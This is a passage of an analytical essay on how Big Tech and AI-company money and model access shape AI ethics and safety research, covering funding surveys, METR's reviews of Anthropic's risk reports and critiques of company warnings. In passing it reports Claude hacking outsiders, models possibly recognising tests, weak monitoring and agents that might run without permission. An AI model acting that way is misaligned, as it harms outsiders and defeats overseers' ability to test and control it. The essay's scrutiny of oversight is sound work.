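Abdalla and Abdalla also tried to measure how common funding from the companies is. They listed the 267 tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Using public web pages and CVs, they recorded whether each professor had ever won a grant or award from one of the 14 companies, and marked those with too little information as unknown. They counted anyone with at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020 as ethics faculty, a total of 49 people.

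| Computer science faculty | Funded by Big Tech | Not funded | Unknown | Share of those known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an AI ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| Without an AI ethics paper | 58 | 58 | 102 | 50% |
| All | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |

The third row does not appear in the paper but follows by subtracting the ethics faculty from the total.

The 58% figure for ethics faculty leaves out the 16 people whose funding the brothers could not establish. If none of them had received company money, the share would be 19 of 49, or 39%. If all had, it would be 35 of 49, or 71%. The share among AI faculty as a whole is also 58%, and among computer scientists with no ethics paper it is only eight points lower. The survey therefore shows that many people who write about AI ethics have taken the companies' money, but not that the companies seek out ethicists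 in particular.

The brothers then widened the measure to include graduate funding and any past job, even an internship. On this measure, 32 of the 33 ethics faculty with known histories (97%) had a tie, compared with 93 of 115 (81%) of the others. This gap is larger, but it's not good evidence of targeting either, because many internships and fellowships come before a researcher's first paper on ethics. The percentages are probably too high for both groups, since a single line on a CV was enough to establish a tie, while ruling one out required a full record.

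Abdalla and Abdalla write that 58% of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", which overstates their findings. A professor who won a Google award for work on computer graphics in 2008 and co-wrote one paper on fairness in 2019 would be among the 58%. The survey did not record what the money was for or compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors.

Mohamed Abdalla would himself count as tied to Big Tech, since he interned at Google in 2017. He says in the Future of Life Institute's *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020) that he cannot assume the internship left him uncorrupted. His paper at least shows that someone with a tie can reach a conclusion the company would dislike.

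The brothers also searched *Nature* and *Science* for opinion pieces published after 2015 on the social effects of AI. They found 17 by academics or people in industry, and 10 of these (59%) had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to Big Tech. The finding matters because these journals reach scientists and officials far outside computer science, but 17 pieces are too few for a precise percentage.

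### Objections and remedies

One conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial" before another accepted it, and Mohamed Abdalla told Williams that the feedback was "clearly very divisive". Some colleagues had objected that peer review already protects research against influence. The brothers answered that medicine and public health also had peer review when tobacco companies were funding research, and that nobody in those fields considers it a solution. Their answer is a good one, because reviewers judge whether a particular study is sound and cannot assess studies that were never done for lack of money.

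Another objection is that industry money does a lot of good. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a 2005 study in which academics with industry funding published more and said that the money let them study newer and more interesting topics. It also repeats the philosopher Bennett Holman's observation that policy researchers tend to favour ties between universities and industry, while philosophers of science tend to condemn them. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that most of the work Big Tech funds is useful. They object to who chooses the questions, since a researcher can be very productive on questions that suit a sponsor.

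Google itself has treated funding as a reason for suspicion. In 2017 it questioned the work of one of its critics, the Campaign for Accountability, because the group received money from Oracle, a competitor of Google.

The brothers want every researcher to post complete funding information online, including past affiliations, and every university to publish a position on whether companies may fund individual researchers directly or only through departments or national funding bodies. They also ask computer scientists to seek out people who disagree with them. Disclosure would have made their own survey much easier, but they think of it as a way to reveal the problem rather than solve it.

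The brothers' most demanding proposal is to separate AI ethics from computer science, as universities separated bioethics from medicine, and to require anyone who studies the companies' effects on society to be financially independent of them. Companies could still pay for technical research. The rule would have to apply only to current ties, because counting past ones would exclude almost all the ethics faculty whose histories the brothers could establish. Researchers would also find it harder to get access to the companies' systems unless governments forced companies to open them to outsiders, which the brothers favour.

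Mohamed Abdalla suggested to Williams that a central body could manage industry funding for elite universities. He doubted this would happen, partly because many senior computer scientists have close ties to the companies. A university that refuses the money on its own loses it to competitors, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

### Later counts

Two later studies used larger samples. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and looked for funders in the acknowledgements. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% of papers acknowledged company money and 51% public or charitable money. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Although the title refers to Big Tech, Gnewuch and Ruas counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit, so the figure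 includes smaller companies. It may also miss some company support, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a grant and may not mention free computing power. The database also lacked NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences.

The company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers that acknowledged no funding. Companies may choose stronger researchers or give them better equipment, and some company-funded papers introduce software that many later papers cite. Whatever the reason, company-funded work has more influence than one would expect from its 10% share.

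*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) studied 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It counted disclosable ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X, meaning funding, employment or collaboration that the journal's rules ask authors to declare. The count covered the previous three to five years, depending on the journal. It found such ties in 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers showed any link to industry. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

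Some of these authors may not have realised that they should declare having co-written a paper with a company's employee. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a similar mix of funding, employment and collaboration in papers that disclosed their ties and papers that did not, so confusion about collaboration probably does not explain all of the missing disclosures.

Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a disclosable tie, and a small group received most of the support. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a tie. Among the academic editors whom the team could identify, 34% had one. The team estimates that about 80% of the papers had a tie somewhere among their authors, editors and reviewers. This estimate is less certain than the other figures because it relies on 82 reviewers who had agreed to let journals name them, and anonymous reviewers may have ties at a different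 rate.

The three studies give very different percentages partly because they count different things.

| Count | Tie counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics faculty (Abdalla and Abdalla) | Grant or award to the professor | Whole career | 58% of those known |
| Opinion pieces (Abdalla and Abdalla) | Any financial tie of any author | Whole career | 59% of 17 |
| Social media papers (Bak-Coleman and colleagues) | Funding, job or collaboration of any author | Last 3 to 5 years | 49% of 295 |
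| AI conference papers (Gnewuch and Ruas) | Company money acknowledged in the paper | That paper | 10% |

If every researcher has a 5% chance of winning a one-year company grant in any given year, 64% will have won at least one after 20 years, but only 19% will have won one in the past four years. A paper by four of these researchers has a 56% chance of including at least one who won a grant in the past four years. If papers acknowledge only the lead author's current grant, 5% of them will acknowledge company money. These percentages differ even though the rate of company funding is the same throughout. It is therefore a mistake to quote 58% as the share of AI ethics research that Big Tech pays for, because that figure describes researchers' careers rather than their papers.

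Bak-Coleman and colleagues went further than the other two studies by comparing topics. Papers on why people share misinformation had more industry ties than average, and papers on platform dynamics, such as how a network's structure affects what spreads, had fewer. Industrial distraction would produce this pattern, but the team could not tell whether ties had changed what researchers studied or whether companies had picked people who already studied users. Such industrial selection would leave the same gap in research on the platforms.

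Unlike Barnes and Bero's study of passive smoking, none of these three studies tests for a funding effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues leave the analysis of findings to future work. Abdalla and Abdalla could have compared the 10 opinion pieces with industry ties to the 7 without, but with so few pieces, only a very large difference would have stood out.

The test is also harder to apply to AI ethics than to the factual question of whether second-hand smoke causes disease, because questions such as whether the police should use facial recognition depend partly on values. It would work best on factual questions, such as whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men. It would miss industry's influence on whether researchers ask if anyone should use the tool at all, which worried Ochigame most.

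## Company money and access in AI safety research

Abdalla and Abdalla wanted everyone who studies technology companies' effects on society to be financially independent of those companies. AI safety research is far from independent, because AI companies employ many of its best-known researchers and own the models that others want to study. The companies support the field through their own staff, grants and fellowships for outsiders, and access to models. People who own company stock also support the field by donating shares.

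### Staff, grants, stock and access

A company has the most control over its own employees. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that scientists at technology companies generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. The company also decides how much computing power safety work gets. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share.

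Universities usually refuse contracts that let a sponsor forbid publication, so a company that gives a grant mainly influences which projects are chosen. In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and OpenAI ran the programme. Two months earlier, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had joined several philanthropists in starting the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund until the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took over in 2025.

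The Alignment Project gives companies less say over which research gets funded, because the UK government's AI Security Institute runs it and selects the projects. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and contributions from Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. It is close to the central body that Mohamed Abdalla thought unlikely, though the companies can still stop paying.

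Fellows in Anthropic's fellows programme work for four months with mentors from the company's staff, on a stipend of $3,850 a week in 2026 plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic expects them to publish, and it hires some of them afterwards. The programme can influence research without anyone censoring the fellows, because it trains them in the kind of research that Anthropic's staff already do.

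The largest sums are in stock. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI's risks. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also mentions a 5% stock contribution by the company to a public benefit fund.

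Donors whose wealth is in an AI company's shares may never ask for a favourable result. But if a researcher's findings led to a law that halved the company's value, the donors would have half as much left to give. Disclosure rules would often fail to reveal this tie, because the researcher would name a foundation as the funder and not the company whose shares it holds.

Access is the hardest kind of support to replace. Anyone can study a model that its developer has released for download, but only the developer can show outsiders its training methods and unreleased models. A researcher who wants to know whether AI agents could escape a company's control has to ask that company for access, much as people who study social media have to ask Meta for data. This is a strong practical argument for working with AI companies, but researchers who do so depend on a company that can end the arrangement.

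### What company researchers study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities. They started with 9,439 papers dated January 2020 to March 2025, and used an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability and sort these by topic. If a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit in proportion to its share of the authors.

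The companies wrote fewer papers on generative AI than the universities did, but their papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers. The companies' safety work concentrated on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and on testing, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight risky uses or effects of AI products. The rates in this table are calculated from their counts.

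| Subject | University papers | Per 1,000 | Company papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| Medicine | 53 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| All eight subjects | 217 | 61 | 67 | 44 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks. The totals support a milder conclusion, because universities also wrote little about the risks. Companies studied errors, which annoy paying customers, at twice the rate universities did. They studied misinformation, which mostly hurts other people, at about a third of the universities' rate. No paper from either group dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

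The count leaves out the system cards that companies publish with new models, which often discuss such risks, and it stops in March 2025. That October, two months after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. No outsider could have produced this figure, and OpenAI chose when to release it.

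Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harms. Company money can't be the whole explanation, because researchers outside the companies have similar preferences. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 71% of them in academia, and interviewed 17. Most agreed that studies of people are valuable, but technical researchers valued them less than others did, and many respondents lacked the time, money or participants to run them. Companies could still strengthen this preference, since they mostly hire and fund technical researchers.

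### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced models. Its money comes mainly from donations, and it says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, earlier described a looser rule that allowed such gifts if they came from junior enough staff and made up less than half of METR's funding. METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models.

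In a broad attack on AI safety groups posted on X, Bass (2026) claimed that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". He pointed to Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which Bass said holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and supports organisations that fund METR. METR does not name Good Ventures among its donors, and any money that reached it indirectly would be a grant, not a salary. There is better evidence for the weaker charge that METR has received money linked to Anthropic investors. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, and it has received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn. Eric Schmidt and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Tallinn had funded research on AI risk for years before Anthropic existed, so its share price is probably not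 his motive.

METR's dependence on access is easier to document. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could redact or veto the review.

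Jurkovic and colleagues agreed the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

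The Council for Tobacco Research probably would not have published anything similar about cigarettes. But the review's main conclusion agreed with Anthropic's, so it was not much of a test of the veto. A review that called the risk high would have been a better test.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would now have access close to an employee's and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. For the assessment that followed, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could tell readers when it had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the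 redactions meant that the public had to take much of the evidence for METR's conclusions on trust.

The assessment did expose one misleading statement. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's best estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR (2026) had also criticised the evidence in Anthropic's previous report, including a miscounted survey answer, and expected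 Anthropic to revise the public text.

The best evidence of the companies' influence comes from METR, which in early 2026 examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. The companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could have left the project without METR telling anyone. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies led it to offer this option and made it slower to challenge redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Most careful authors would cut such claims anyway. The option to leave unannounced is more worrying, because a company that expected a bad result could withdraw and readers would see only the companies that stayed.

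Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He says accounting rules would disqualify an auditor with ties as close as some of these. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place in banks. Gyges's objection to that comparison is a good one, because a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

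Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard to apply. Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself. If she is right, METR's independence from Anthropic would not be enough to make its private judgement reliable, and other researchers would need to see the evidence and argue about it.

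### Whether the companies' warnings serve them

Cigarette makers spent decades denying that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement in May 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. Their employees also write about the dangers of AI. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher posting as evhub (2025) thought that current models were pretty well aligned but remained "very worried about alignment in the future".

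Warnings about future models do little to hurt sales today, so admissions about current models are better evidence of candour. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company also disclosed a gap in a safety filter relevant to chemical and biological weapons, which it had not noticed for eleven months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good test results less reassuring.

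Critics reply that talk of danger advertises the product, since a system that could threaten humanity must also be very powerful. The historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that repeats a technology's sales pitch. Amodei answers, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, that Anthropic has made sacrifices for the sake of caution. He cites strict filters on biological questions, a delayed model release and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were sacrifices but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

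Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had listed things Anthropic did that fit badly with its warnings, including deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei said a company has to be at the frontier to raise standards across the industry. That may be true, but the argument would justify almost any amount of growth. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, while Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down.

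Other critics think the warnings draw attention away from present harms. Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their co-authors made this case in March 2023 in response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted regulators to deal with exploited workers, data taken without consent and the concentration of power. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim in experiments with 10,800 people, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This result is reassuring about public opinion, but the experiments did not examine research budgets, where Strauss and colleagues' finding on bias supports the critics.

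Some risks that once seemed distant are also now present. By 2026 Anthropic had to explain incidents in which its model Claude hacked outsiders. Calvin criticised a letter in which the company told Congress that a misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. A company known for warning about misalignment had played down a possible example in its own product, which is much closer to how other industries have behaved.

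The last charge is that companies want rules that only large firms can meet. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said in 2023 that big companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". California's S.B. 53, the AI safety law that Anthropic supported that year, does not fit this charge well, since its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 is more awkward for the company. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Those provisions would protect Anthropic more from regulators than from small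 competitors.
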